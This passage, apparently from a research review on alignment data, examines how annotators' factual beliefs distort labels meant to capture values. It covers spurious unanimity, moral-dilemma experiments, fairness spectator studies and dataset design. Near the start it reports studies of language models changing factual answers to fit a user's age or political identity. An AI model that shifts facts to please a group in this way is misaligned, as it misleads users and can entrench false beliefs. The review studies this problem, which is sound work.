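### Giving a group's mistaken belief back to it

Majority voting can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share, such as French respondents' excessive pessimism about what the carbon tax would cost them. A developer who wanted a model to reflect French values might conclude from the verdicts that French people oppose carbon taxes on principle. The model might then stress the cost to households whenever a French user asked about the tax. Users would hear their own mistaken belief from a source that seemed independent, and might hold it more firmly. If the developer collected new labels from them, their opposition would look even more like a settled value.

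Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on human ratings has this kind of effect. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to rate answers higher when those answers already feel right to them. Their misconceptions are often systematic. For example, people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate how many people live in extreme poverty. Kazeev and Phan also cite psychological research that found repetition can make a falsehood feel truer. They do not measure whether a model trained on a group's labels repeats the group's false beliefs to its members, and we found no 2025 or 2026 study that does.

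Some studies have found behaviour consistent with this error. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real chatbot conversations from people whose age, gender and ethnicity they knew, and added a new question to the end of each. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave different answers depending on who had written the conversation. On factual questions about politically charged topics such as climate change, the answers leaned more conservative for older people and more liberal for younger ones, although the correct answer does not depend on the age of the person asking. The researchers did not trace the differences to labels from those groups, and the models could have learned them from ordinary text.

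In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of users' stated opinions and political identities separately. They gave 13 models short news items containing evidence for both sides of a US political issue. Some prompts added an opinion, some described the user as belonging to a political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and some did both. Both kinds of information shifted the models' stances, but the models most affected by opinions were not always the most affected by identity. A shift based on identity alone is closer to the error discussed here, because the user hasn't expressed a view. However, the descriptions included the group's political profile, so the models did not have to rely only on what they had learned about the group in training.

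Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examined what happens if beliefs keep passing back and forth. In their mathematical model, an AI system and many users try to estimate the same quantity. The users make their own observations, report their beliefs to the AI, and hear its combined estimate. They treat that estimate as independent evidence even though it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The outcome depends on this product:

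number of users × weight the AI gives each user's belief × weight each user gives the AI's belief

A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as equally reliable as one's own. If the product of the number of users and the two weights is 1 or less, the users' beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a false belief, even though its members keep making new observations. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the group finds the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4, so the group becomes confident in a false belief. Having many users doesn't guarantee this outcome, because people may give less weight to beliefs that come from a larger group.

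The evidence from real use is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between ChatGPT models and about 167,000 users, and found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages tended to fall after the site switched to a new version of a model. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed at the same time. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean that users hold false beliefs, because people who learn a fact may talk about it in more similar ways.

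A developer can check for this error by asking a model the same factual question on behalf of users from different groups. If the answer changes with the group, the model is probably treating the group's beliefs as part of what the group wants to hear.

### Matching verdicts that hide different values

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor, traditional country where everyone wants a bridge to a rapidly modernising neighbour. Some people expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and customs, and hope these will replace a way of life they see as backward. The others want to preserve that way of life, and expect only a little extra trade and convenience. A developer who surveyed them and recorded their unanimous support as a shared desire for modernisation would be wrong about the second group, and could not predict how people would vote on a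 law to protect traditional farms.

Annotators A and C are in a similar position over the phone ban. Such differences appear in a dataset when people agree on one item but split on a closely related one. A developer can trace the split only if the dataset records who gave which answer. The first release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for training models, contained only the mean scores of five annotators, though *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update includes the individual ratings. Mean scores can show that people disagreed more on the second item, but not whether the same people would also split on a third.

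Labelling instructions can also hide differences in people's reasons. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether models take consistent positions on controversial issues. Under its annotation guidelines, someone who says X is right disagrees with someone who says X is wrong, "irrespective of the reasons". This rule makes sense for checking whether two verdicts conflict, but the labels would be a poor guide to people's values, as the verdicts on the phone ban were.

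Annotators may also give the same verdict as others without having a settled value behind it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often give answers that express no real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. Someone who has never thought about embryo screening may agree with the majority today and disagree next month. Asking the same person again would identify some of these answers, though a consistent answer could still depend on a false belief.

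### Agreement that exists only because beliefs conflict

A and C would still agree about the phone ban if they shared a belief that it was likely to work. In other cases, no shared belief could support the agreement. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back out. Each man values winning at 1, losing and dying at −5, and having no duel at 0.

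Each man thinks he has a 0.85 chance of winning, so he expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10 from the duel. This is better than 0, so both agree to fight. Their beliefs cannot both be right, because only one man can win and their chances add up to 1.7.

Suppose instead that they accept a single probability *p* that the first man wins. Their expected values are then:

first man: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) = 6*p* − 5

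second man: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−5) = 1 − 6*p*

| Shared probability that the first man wins | First man expects | Second man expects | Who wants to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +0.10 | −4.10 | First man only |
| 0.50 | −2.00 | −2.00 | Neither |
| 0.15 | −4.10 | +0.10 | Second man only |

The two values add up to −4 whatever *p* is, so they can't both be positive, and no shared belief would make both men want to fight. The first wants to fight only if *p* is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6.

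Mongin calls this agreement for conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity*. It is a problem for the Pareto principle, a standard assumption in economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives society no reason to act. Society has to rely on the reasons behind the preference, and the duellists' reasons contradict each other. It does not follow that society should do the opposite of what they prefer. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

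Even a unanimous vote among annotators may not reveal a shared value. If they all label an act "acceptable" for contradictory reasons, the developer should mark the label as unresolved rather than reverse it. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory, two people who assign different probabilities and rank two outcomes in opposite ways will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. This result doesn't show how common such cases are among the items annotators see.

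The same thing can happen when people choose rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each side thinks more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Similarly, if a developer asked the public whether a model should follow the majority on contested moral questions, nearly everyone might say yes because they expect to be in the majority.

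Collecting beliefs and values separately, combining each across the group, and calculating a group verdict from the results is a solution with a serious limit. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. They proved that the only procedures that always meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning they take the group's beliefs from one person alone.

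Suppose an observer of the duel takes a weighted average of the two men's beliefs and another of their values. With equal weights, the duel is worth −2, so the observer rejects an option that both men want. The observer approves of the duel only if one man gets more than 97% of the weight on both beliefs and values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to people who do not follow the expected-utility formula, so replacing the formula doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

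A developer who combines annotators' beliefs and values separately must therefore be willing to overrule some unanimous labels, because those labels may not express the group's combined beliefs and values. The theorem is about what a procedure can guarantee for every possible set of annotators, though, and the conflict may never arise in a dataset where people's beliefs are similar.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto principle. They require society to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. If a fair coin decided who died in the duel, both men would accept the same probabilities, expect −2 and refuse, and society would have to respect their refusal. Formally, if everyone is indifferent between two options whose outcome probabilities they agree on, society must be indifferent too. Gilboa and colleagues prove that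 society's beliefs and values are then weighted combinations of its members' beliefs and values. The condition does not prevent one person from getting all the weight, so a non-dictatorial result needs further assumptions.

Agreement between annotators' labels should count as evidence of shared values only on items where the annotators expect the same outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that alignment researchers who favour combining people's preferences often rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. That theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it does not justify combining the labels of annotators who disagree about the facts.

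Even agreement about probabilities can mislead if people know different things. In an example adapted from Mongin, two people each secretly draw and replace a ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Both draw a white ball. Each thinks the other probably drew a black one, so each gives a 5% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Averaging their answers also gives 5%. But an observer who knows how the draws work can infer from these answers that both balls were white, so the total is two, which is even.

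*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for the weaker Pareto condition, which can require society to endorse a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their information. Similarly, two annotators who each know a different fact about a case may agree on a label that neither would choose if they knew both facts. Letting annotators share information before they label cases would help, but they might also influence each other's values.

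Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that counts a unanimous preference only if some single belief would lead everyone to it. People do not have to agree about the facts already. The phone ban passes for A and C, and the duel fails. But a preference can pass even if the belief that would support it is false. If the ban had only a 0.1 chance of working, A would be approving by mistake, and it would still be unsafe to treat the label as a value that A and C share.

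### Dismissing a real value as ignorance

A person can have a false belief and a verdict that doesn't depend on it. The American video about the economic costs of taxes, for example, changed people's beliefs without significantly changing their support for progressive income taxes. A developer who has seen the problems above may start to treat every unwelcome verdict as a factual mistake, but removing everyone who got the economics wrong would also remove some real values from the data.

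In conversation, a model can also mistake a person's values for a lack of information. Suppose a woman says she doesn't want a camera in her elderly father's bedroom, even though she knows it would detect falls. A model that assumes she is misinformed may respond with statistics about falls, but she already accepts those statistics and gives more weight to her father's privacy.

People may also accept the same facts but disagree about which ones matter. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that this is often why facts cannot settle a conflict of values, and that an AI system should leave the conflict visible instead of playing it down. The woman's brother might focus on how many falls the camera would catch, while she focuses on how their father would feel when he noticed the camera. More research on either point would not settle how to weigh one against the other.

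People often leave their values unstated, and even a careful analyst may mistake their silence for agreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses three debates about the risks of AI and finds that the speakers disagreed more about what would happen, and how the world works, than about which outcomes were desirable. Differences in values were not the largest source of conflict in any of the debates. This could suggest that better evidence would settle much of the argument, but the speakers may also have disagreed about values they didn't mention. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by reconstructing unstated premises. The speakers were mostly experts or people close to the field, so the pattern may not hold for an ordinary panel of annotators.

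Developers can check for this error by comparing people who know the relevant facts with people who don't. If a knowledge test would remove many more labels from one religious or political group than from others, developers can look at the members of that group who passed. If they give the same verdicts as the members who failed, ignorance of those facts is probably not the main reason for the group's view. However, people who pass may differ from those who fail in other ways, such as education, and may still share a false belief that the test didn't cover.

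A developer can overrule a person's values without treating them as factual mistakes. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train models to fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow for different values only within those limits. Their standards would stop a model from helping someone steer a public job to a cousin, even where such favours are normal. The person asking may understand the harm that corruption does and still put family first. In that case, the developer should record the refusal as overruling a value. Recording it as correcting a factual mistake would wrongly imply that better information would have changed the person's mind.

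## Writing scenarios whose stated facts people accept

The most obvious way to keep people's factual beliefs out of their verdicts is to tell everyone the same facts. A scenario about the phone ban could say that the ban will work. Annotators A and B, who disagreed only about that, should then give the same verdict. A fact that readers are told to take as given is called a *stipulated fact*. Stipulating a fact helps only if readers accept it, and psychologists have found that many don't. If B reads that the ban will work but still gives it a one-in-ten chance, B will disapprove as before. The developer will then be even more confident in the mistaken conclusion that B's values differ from A's.

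### Killing one person to save five

Most of the evidence comes from dilemmas in which someone can save five people by killing one. Psychologists usually take approval of the killing as a sign that the respondent judges acts by their outcomes, and disapproval as a sign that the respondent follows a rule against killing. Both interpretations depend on the respondent believing that the killing would save the five.

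Shou and Song (2017) tested that assumption with two stories in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*. In the car dilemma, participants imagine driving a truck towards a sharp bend near a cliff when a car carrying five people stops in front of them. They can hit the car or swerve into a bystander. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person off a cliff.

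For the first study, 112 people recruited online each read one of the two stories and said which action was morally better. Of those who read the car dilemma, 82% said killing the one person was better, compared with 47% of those who read the hostage dilemma. Participants then estimated how likely each outcome was. They thought the five were more likely to be saved in the car dilemma. People were also more likely to favour killing the one if they gave the five a better chance of being saved, or if they felt surer that the five would die otherwise. Part of the gap between 82% and 47% may therefore come from doubts about whether pushing would help, rather than from an objection to pushing someone with one's own hands.

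This study had two weaknesses. People gave their estimates after their verdicts, so they could have picked estimates that made the verdict look sensible. The stories also said only who would die, and left readers to infer who would survive. The second study, with 401 people, stated both outcomes, for example that "James will die and the five people will not die". Participants still doubted them. On average they gave the stated deaths a probability of about 0.77 and the stated survivals about 0.54, when full acceptance would have meant 1 for both. The averages for each dilemma, worked out here from Shou and Song's regression results, were roughly these:

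| Stated outcome | Car dilemma | Hostage dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| If you kill the one, the five survive | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| If you kill the one, that person dies | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| If you do nothing, the five die | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| If you do nothing, the one survives | 0.62 | 0.40 |

On the stated facts, killing leaves five survivors and doing nothing leaves one, a gain of four lives. The gain is smaller on the perceived facts. Assuming the five live or die together, killing in the car dilemma leaves an average of 5 × 0.74 + 0.20 = 3.9 survivors and doing nothing leaves 0.62 + 5 × 0.26 = 1.9, a gain of about two lives. In the hostage dilemma, killing leaves 5 × 0.40 + 0.14 = 2.1 and doing nothing leaves 0.40 + 5 × 0.32 = 2.0. Someone with these average beliefs would expect pushing James to save almost no additional lives, and could refuse even if they cared only about how many people live.

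The second study also tested whether people adjusted their estimates to fit verdicts they had already given. One group gave verdicts first and another gave estimates first, so such adjustment should have made their estimates differ. A third group had an extra option in which nobody died, such as negotiating with the gangster until the police arrived. About nine in ten of them took it, so they had no choice between the original two options to defend. All three groups gave similar estimates, and in the first two the link between estimates and verdicts was about equally strong. This makes it unlikely that people adjusted their estimates to fit a recorded verdict. They could still have reached a verdict silently before answering, though, and detecting beliefs that people invent to support a verdict takes other methods.

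Beliefs about the outcomes probably don't explain everything. Shou and Song report that almost everyone who rejected killing had given estimates that made killing the option with the higher expected value. But the formula they print favours killing, because it subtracts some chances of survival that a plain count of survivors would add. On the plain count above, the two options in the hostage dilemma are nearly equal. A later experiment that stated the outcomes as numbers gives better evidence that other values matter.

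### Stating outcomes as numbers

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 dilemmas that psychologists commonly use. In only 14% of their answers, participants treated it as certain that killing one person would save five others. They treated the one person's death as certain in 38%.

Acceptance also varied by story. In the two best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one, the person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and 42% of participants were certain that this would save the five. In the other, the person can push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and only 11% were certain that this would save them. Researchers have often attributed the different verdicts on these cases to people's emotional reaction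 to using physical force, but readers also think that diverting the trolley is more likely to work.

The word "will" may be part of the trouble, because people use it for what they expect as well as for what is certain. In a second experiment, 138 people read that the outcomes "will" happen and 134 read that they had a "100% chance" of happening. In all seven dilemmas for which the paper lists results, more people favoured killing when they read "100% chance". The share was 43% rather than 36% for the footbridge dilemma, and 81% rather than 71% for a dilemma about a lifeboat. Numbers may also prompt people to calculate, so the wording may have changed how they judged as well as what they believed.

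Even when told that pushing the man had a 100% chance of saving five people, 57% of participants would not push him. Shou and colleagues did not ask these participants how likely they thought the push was to work, and some may have doubted the stated chance too. Still, the result is hard to explain unless many people object to the act itself.

*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in seven studies with 968 participants. When participants were told that an action would have a particular outcome, they substituted their own estimates of how likely it was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments. The researchers warn that features such as intention, which psychologists treat as morally important in themselves, may affect judgments partly by making an outcome seem more or less likely. A designer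 who adds "deliberately" to one of two otherwise identical items could therefore change how much harm annotators expect, as well as what they think of the motive.

People respond to stated probabilities, but not always as a designer would predict. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), participants judged a plan that would certainly save two people but raise the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The expected loss is one life (0.25 × 4) whatever the starting risk. But on a scale from −5 to +5, participants rated the plan +1.55 when the risk rose from 0% to 25%, and −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%. When the plan was to kill one bystander to cut the risk to a group of eight by 25 points, the starting risk made no significant difference.

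In a further experiment, Ryazanov and colleagues asked people to recall the bystanders' risk before and after the plan, and 71% got both right. Even among these people, the final level of risk strongly affected the verdict, while the size of the increase had no detectable effect. Designers should therefore state the risk both with and without the act, because readers given only the increase have to guess the final level, which they care about most. A correct answer to a recall question shows only that someone read the number. B could report that the text gives the ban a 70% chance and still not believe it.

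### The "harmless" incest story

Readers' disbelief also weakens a well-known argument that people condemn acts without having reasons. The argument rests mainly on responses to Haidt's story of a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who secretly have sex once. When Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students in 2000, 80% disapproved at first. Whenever students cited harm, the interviewer replied that no harm was done, and 68% still disapproved at the end. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, meaning stubbornly keeping a moral judgment without reasons to support it. Haidt took it as evidence that such judgments come from quick emotional reactions.

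Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked whether readers believed the story. They had 24 students rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students readily believed that the pair would keep their secret (average rating 83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20).

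The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. Their script added that the siblings had no regrets, and the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the students who heard this changed their verdict, but they withdrew most of their reasons. At some point, 15 of the 21 agreed with a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which counts as dumbfounded on Haidt's test. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those asked about the contradiction said they had felt pressed to answer as if harm were impossible, or thought the interviewer required it.

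The interview had changed what the students were willing to say but not what they believed. An instruction such as "assume that nobody is harmed" could have the same effect on annotators. They would leave harm out of their written explanations, but it would still influence their verdicts, and the developer would mistake those verdicts for evidence of a value unrelated to harm.

In the last study, 53 students gave a verdict on the story. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm can be wrong when nobody is harmed. Only 14 accepted both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. Ten of these 14 had approved of what the siblings did, compared with 7 of the other 39 students. The researchers interviewed the other four of the 14, who had disapproved. One changed her verdict, another gave up the principle, and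 a third said he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth still disapproved and could not reconcile this with his other answers.

Royzman and colleagues give the rate of dumbfounding as 1 in 53 students, but 1 in 14 is fairer, because the other 39 had a possible reason for disapproving and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. At either rate, the story is poor evidence that most people condemn without reasons, because most of the students expected harm or thought the act wrong in itself.

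It is harder to tell whether those reasons produced the verdict. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reasons or rationalizations* that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that the judgment was based on it, so an endorsement alone should not rule out dumbfounding.

Some readers may accept every stated fact and still object to the risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody but has endangered people. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, used a version of the story about first cousins. Among 238 people, those who thought that harm could easily have resulted judged the act more severely, with a correlation of 0.64. In another of their experiments, drawing attention to harms that could have happened but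 didn't made verdicts on such stories harsher. In a follow-up sample, disgust correlated more strongly with the verdict (0.80) than perceived risk did (0.61), so the correlations do not show which of them matters more. To remove harm from a scenario, a designer has to say what the people involved could have expected beforehand, as well as how things turned out.

### Checking whether people accept a fact

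A designer should first state the fact precisely. In "The ban will prevent bullying," the word "bullying" condemns the behavior as well as describing it, and readers can't tell how much of it the ban will prevent. A better statement is "The ban will cut threatening messages between pupils from about 100 a month to about 30."

The scenario should then explain why the fact holds. For the phone ban, it could say that the school tried the ban for a year in a random half of its classes, and that threatening messages fell by this amount in those classes but not in the others. The explanation should address the doubt readers are most likely to have. In the hostage dilemma, that is probably whether the gangster would keep his word, and repeating that the hostages will live doesn't address it. The added line about the siblings having no regrets failed in a similar way, since readers could easily imagine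 regrets coming later. None of the experiments above tested whether an explanation makes people accept a fact, so a designer should first try the scenario on a small group, with and without the explanation.

After that, annotators should say how likely they think the outcome is. A question such as "Did you accept the facts in the text?" encourages people to say yes out of politeness. It is better to ask, "If this school adopts the ban, what is the chance that threatening messages fall by at least half? Say what you really expect, even if the text says something else." Annotators should also estimate what would happen without the ban. An open question about what else they expect can reveal outcomes the designer didn't think of, such as the bullying moving to the walk home.

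An answer of 50% is ambiguous. Shou and colleagues found a peak at 50% for all four outcomes they asked about, and some people probably give that answer to mean that they have no idea. A separate "don't know" option would help identify them.

The order of the questions may matter too. It made no significant difference to the verdicts in Shou and Song's second study, but an experiment by Stanley and colleagues suggests that thinking about possible harm can make people judge more harshly. A designer can ask half of the annotators for the verdict first and the other half for the estimate first, and compare the two groups.

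### Excluding people, adjusting answers or rewriting the scenario

Some annotators' estimates will still be far from the stated figure. Excluding these people is the simplest response, but it can remove most of the sample. If Shou and colleagues had included only participants who were certain that the plan would save the five, they would have kept 35 of their 84 participants for the diverted trolley and 9 for the footbridge. A looser cutoff keeps more people, but some of them will have doubts about the stated outcome.

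Exclusion also biases the result if people who doubt the fact have different values from those who accept it. Suppose that 100 annotators judge the phone ban. Sixty believe that it will work, and 45 of them approve. Forty don't believe it, and 10 of them approve. People who distrust schools may also care more about pupils' freedom, so suppose that only 20 of these 40 would approve even if they were convinced. If everyone accepted the fact, 65% would approve. The raw data give 55%, which is ten points too low, and excluding the disbelievers gives 75%, which is ten points too high.

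Shou and colleagues suggest adjusting for people's estimates instead. The analyst includes the estimates in a statistical model and uses it to predict the verdicts people would give if they all accepted the stated figure. This keeps everyone in the data, but the analyst has to assume how much a change in belief would change each person's verdict, which depends on that person's values.

Annotator B values preventing bullying at 10, so raising the belief from 0.1 to a stated 0.7 adds 10 × 0.6 = 6 points and correctly changes the score from −3 to +3. Annotator D also starts with a belief of 0.1 and puts lost freedom at 4, but values preventing bullying at only 2, so D's score is 0.1 × 2 − 4 = −3.8. Adding the same 6 points would raise it to +2.2, which means approval. But if D really came to believe 0.7, the score would be 0.7 × 2 − 4 = −2.6, and D would still disapprove. Applying one adjustment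 to everyone assumes that they all place the same value on preventing bullying, when that value is what the developer is trying to measure.

The model also needs a formula for how beliefs affect verdicts, and one based on expected deaths may not work. In the 2021 experiments, people comparing two plans preferred raising the risk to four bystanders from 0% to 85% over raising it from 85% to 100% for another four, although the first plan adds 3.4 expected deaths and the second 0.6. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond killing one to save five* that verdicts followed the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost quite closely when the harm was uncertain, but departed from expected value when the rescue was uncertain. If hardly anyone accepts the stated figure, the model also has to predict verdicts for a belief that almost nobody in the data holds.

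Rewriting the scenario avoids these statistical problems, but annotators then judge a different case. The designer can add a better explanation or replace the claim with a more modest one, for instance that the ban will cut threatening messages by a third. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues replaced an abstract story about a plan to save people with a concrete one about shooting down a missile. People were more willing to act in the concrete version at all three sizes tested, from killing 1 to save 2 up to killing 100 to save 200. Within each version, willingness barely varied with size, so the rewrite changed the overall level of approval but not that pattern. A developer should not pool verdicts from before and after a rewrite as if they were answers to the same question.

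Making a scenario easier to believe can also make it less realistic. Few schools have run a year-long randomised trial of a phone ban, and people who approve of a ban backed by such a trial may oppose the one their own school is considering. Scenarios that state outcomes as certain have the same drawback, because a model's users rarely know for sure what will happen. Decisions with real stakes and known facts are less artificial, but researchers can create them for far fewer moral questions.

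If a trial run shows that many people doubt the stated fact, rewriting the scenario is usually worthwhile, because it takes little effort before the main collection and neither of the other methods works well when few people accept the fact. If only some people doubt it, the developer can keep all the answers and calculate the result with everyone, without the disbelievers, and with an adjustment. If the three results differ substantially, the developer should record the group's values on that item as unknown.

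## Using choices with known facts to measure values

Readers can doubt the facts in a scenario, partly because they know it is invented. Economists avoid some of this doubt by creating a real event, telling people what caused it, and letting them decide what happens next. In a *fixed-facts choice* like this, everyone hears the same relevant facts and has reason to accept them, so differences in choice point to differences in values. The best-known examples are about unequal pay. People who argue about pay often disagree both about what caused a gap, which is a factual question, and about whether that cause justifies it, which depends on their values.

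### The spectator experiment

In a spectator experiment, two strangers do the same small job and one of them gets all the money. A third person, the spectator, learns why and may move some of the money to the other worker. The spectator gains nothing either way, so self-interest should not affect the choice.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden ran a large version for *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), with 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. It had five steps:

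1. Workers on an online job site completed an assignment without knowing what it would pay.
2. The researchers paired the workers and provisionally gave one of them $6 and the other nothing.
3. A spectator learned what had caused the gap.
4. The spectator either left the money alone or moved some of it to the other worker.
5. The researchers paid both workers what the spectator had decided.

Each spectator faced one of three conditions, assigned at random. In the luck condition, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the merit condition, the more productive worker got it. The cost condition also used a lottery, but the lottery winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker gained.

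The researchers represent a spectator's choice with this formula:

share given to the unpaid worker = share the spectator thinks fair − (cost of moving money ÷ weight the spectator puts on fairness)

When moving money costs nothing, the last term is zero, and the choice shows what the spectator thinks is fair.

The researchers also tried to keep other beliefs out of the choice. Spectators knew that the workers had not heard about the pay in advance, so they could not suppose that one had tried harder to earn it. They also knew that the workers would never find out who had originally received the $6, so nobody would feel robbed. They did not know the workers' nationality. But the researchers did not say how much more productive the better worker had been, so spectators had to guess. Someone who imagined a narrow win might split the money equally because of that guess, so the luck condition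 is the better test of values.

### Americans and Norwegians

Americans left more inequality between the two workers than Norwegians did in all three conditions, including when a lottery decided who got paid. Americans also accept more inequality in their country than Norwegians do in theirs, and one common explanation is that Americans are more likely to think the rich earned their money through hard work. That belief is irrelevant when pay is decided by lottery, so it doesn't explain the difference in that condition.

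Almås and colleagues used the choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. *Egalitarians* think the workers should get equal pay whatever caused the gap. *Meritocrats* accept a gap caused by performance but not one caused by luck. *Libertarians* accept both. The percentages of equal splits below come from Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), a working-paper version of the same study.

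| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally, luck condition | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally, merit condition | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Split equally, cost condition | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Estimated egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Estimated meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Estimated libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |

The share of egalitarians is the share who split the money equally in the merit condition, and the share of libertarians is the share who left everything with the lottery winner. The researchers calculated the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share who favoured the lottery winner from the share who favoured the better performer. The remaining 18% of Americans and 8% of Norwegians fit none of these types.

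The United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats. They differ mainly in that the United States has more than twice the share of libertarians and Norway has more than twice the share of egalitarians. Accepted inequality also differed more between the countries than between conservatives and others within either country. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (one worker gets everything), Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. In the United States, the average was 0.51 for conservatives and 0.40 for others. In Norway, it was 0.32 for conservatives and 0.19 for others.

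These results are good evidence that the two populations differ in values as well as in factual beliefs. They do not show how much of the difference between American and Norwegian welfare policy comes from values, because factual beliefs about each country may matter a lot when people vote on real taxes.

### Sixty countries

In 2018, Almås, Cappelen, Tungodden and Erik Sørensen put a simpler version into the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries took part. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Fairness Across the World*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Spectators could leave the workers with $6 and $0, or change the split to $4.50 and $1.50 or to $3 each. In the cost condition, half of any money they moved was lost, so these two options became $3.60 and $1.20 or $2 each.

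The cause of the gap mattered much more than the cost of reducing it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, people left an average inequality of 0.37 in the luck condition, 0.42 when redistribution was costly, and 0.68 in the merit condition. Merit therefore raised inequality by 0.31 and cost raised it by 0.05. Slides from an earlier draft, by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), give a smaller merit effect of 0.26, which is still about five times the effect of cost.

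People in different countries disagreed mostly about luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that, averaged over the three conditions, Norwegians left the least inequality and Chinese participants the most. The libertarian view was most common in China and India. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in both countries opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. The meritocratic view was most common in countries that are democratic, richer, more equal and more individualistic.

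The survey asked separately about factual beliefs. For example, people rated how much they agreed that luck is a main reason the rich in their country are richer than the poor, and that the rich would work and invest less if the government raised their taxes. People around the world tended to think that luck plays a bigger role than merit, but they disagreed more about whether higher taxes would reduce work and investment.

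In the draft results, people's choices as spectators were uncorrelated with their factual beliefs. For example, people who refused to let a lottery winner keep everything were no more likely than others to think that the rich in their own country were lucky. A developer can't infer one from the other and needs both, because each helps predict whether a person wants the government to reduce inequality.

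The 60-country study can't show which type any one person is, because each spectator made only one choice. Someone who splits the money equally after a lottery could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. To tell which, researchers would need the same person to also judge a gap caused by performance.

### Measuring values and beliefs in the same person

In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) let spectators move money between two workers, one who started with $4 and one who started with nothing. Each spectator decided how much to move when a lottery had caused the gap and how much when performance had. The order was random, and spectators made their first choice without knowing what the second cause would be. For one spectator in four, the researchers carried out one of the choices with real workers. They collected 1,975 sets of answers in the United States, about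 500 of them from people taking part for a second time.

People who moved $2 both times counted as egalitarians (11.9%), and those who moved nothing either time counted as libertarians (5.3%). People who moved $2 after the lottery but less after the contest counted as meritocrats (49.7%). The other 33.1% fitted none of these definitions.

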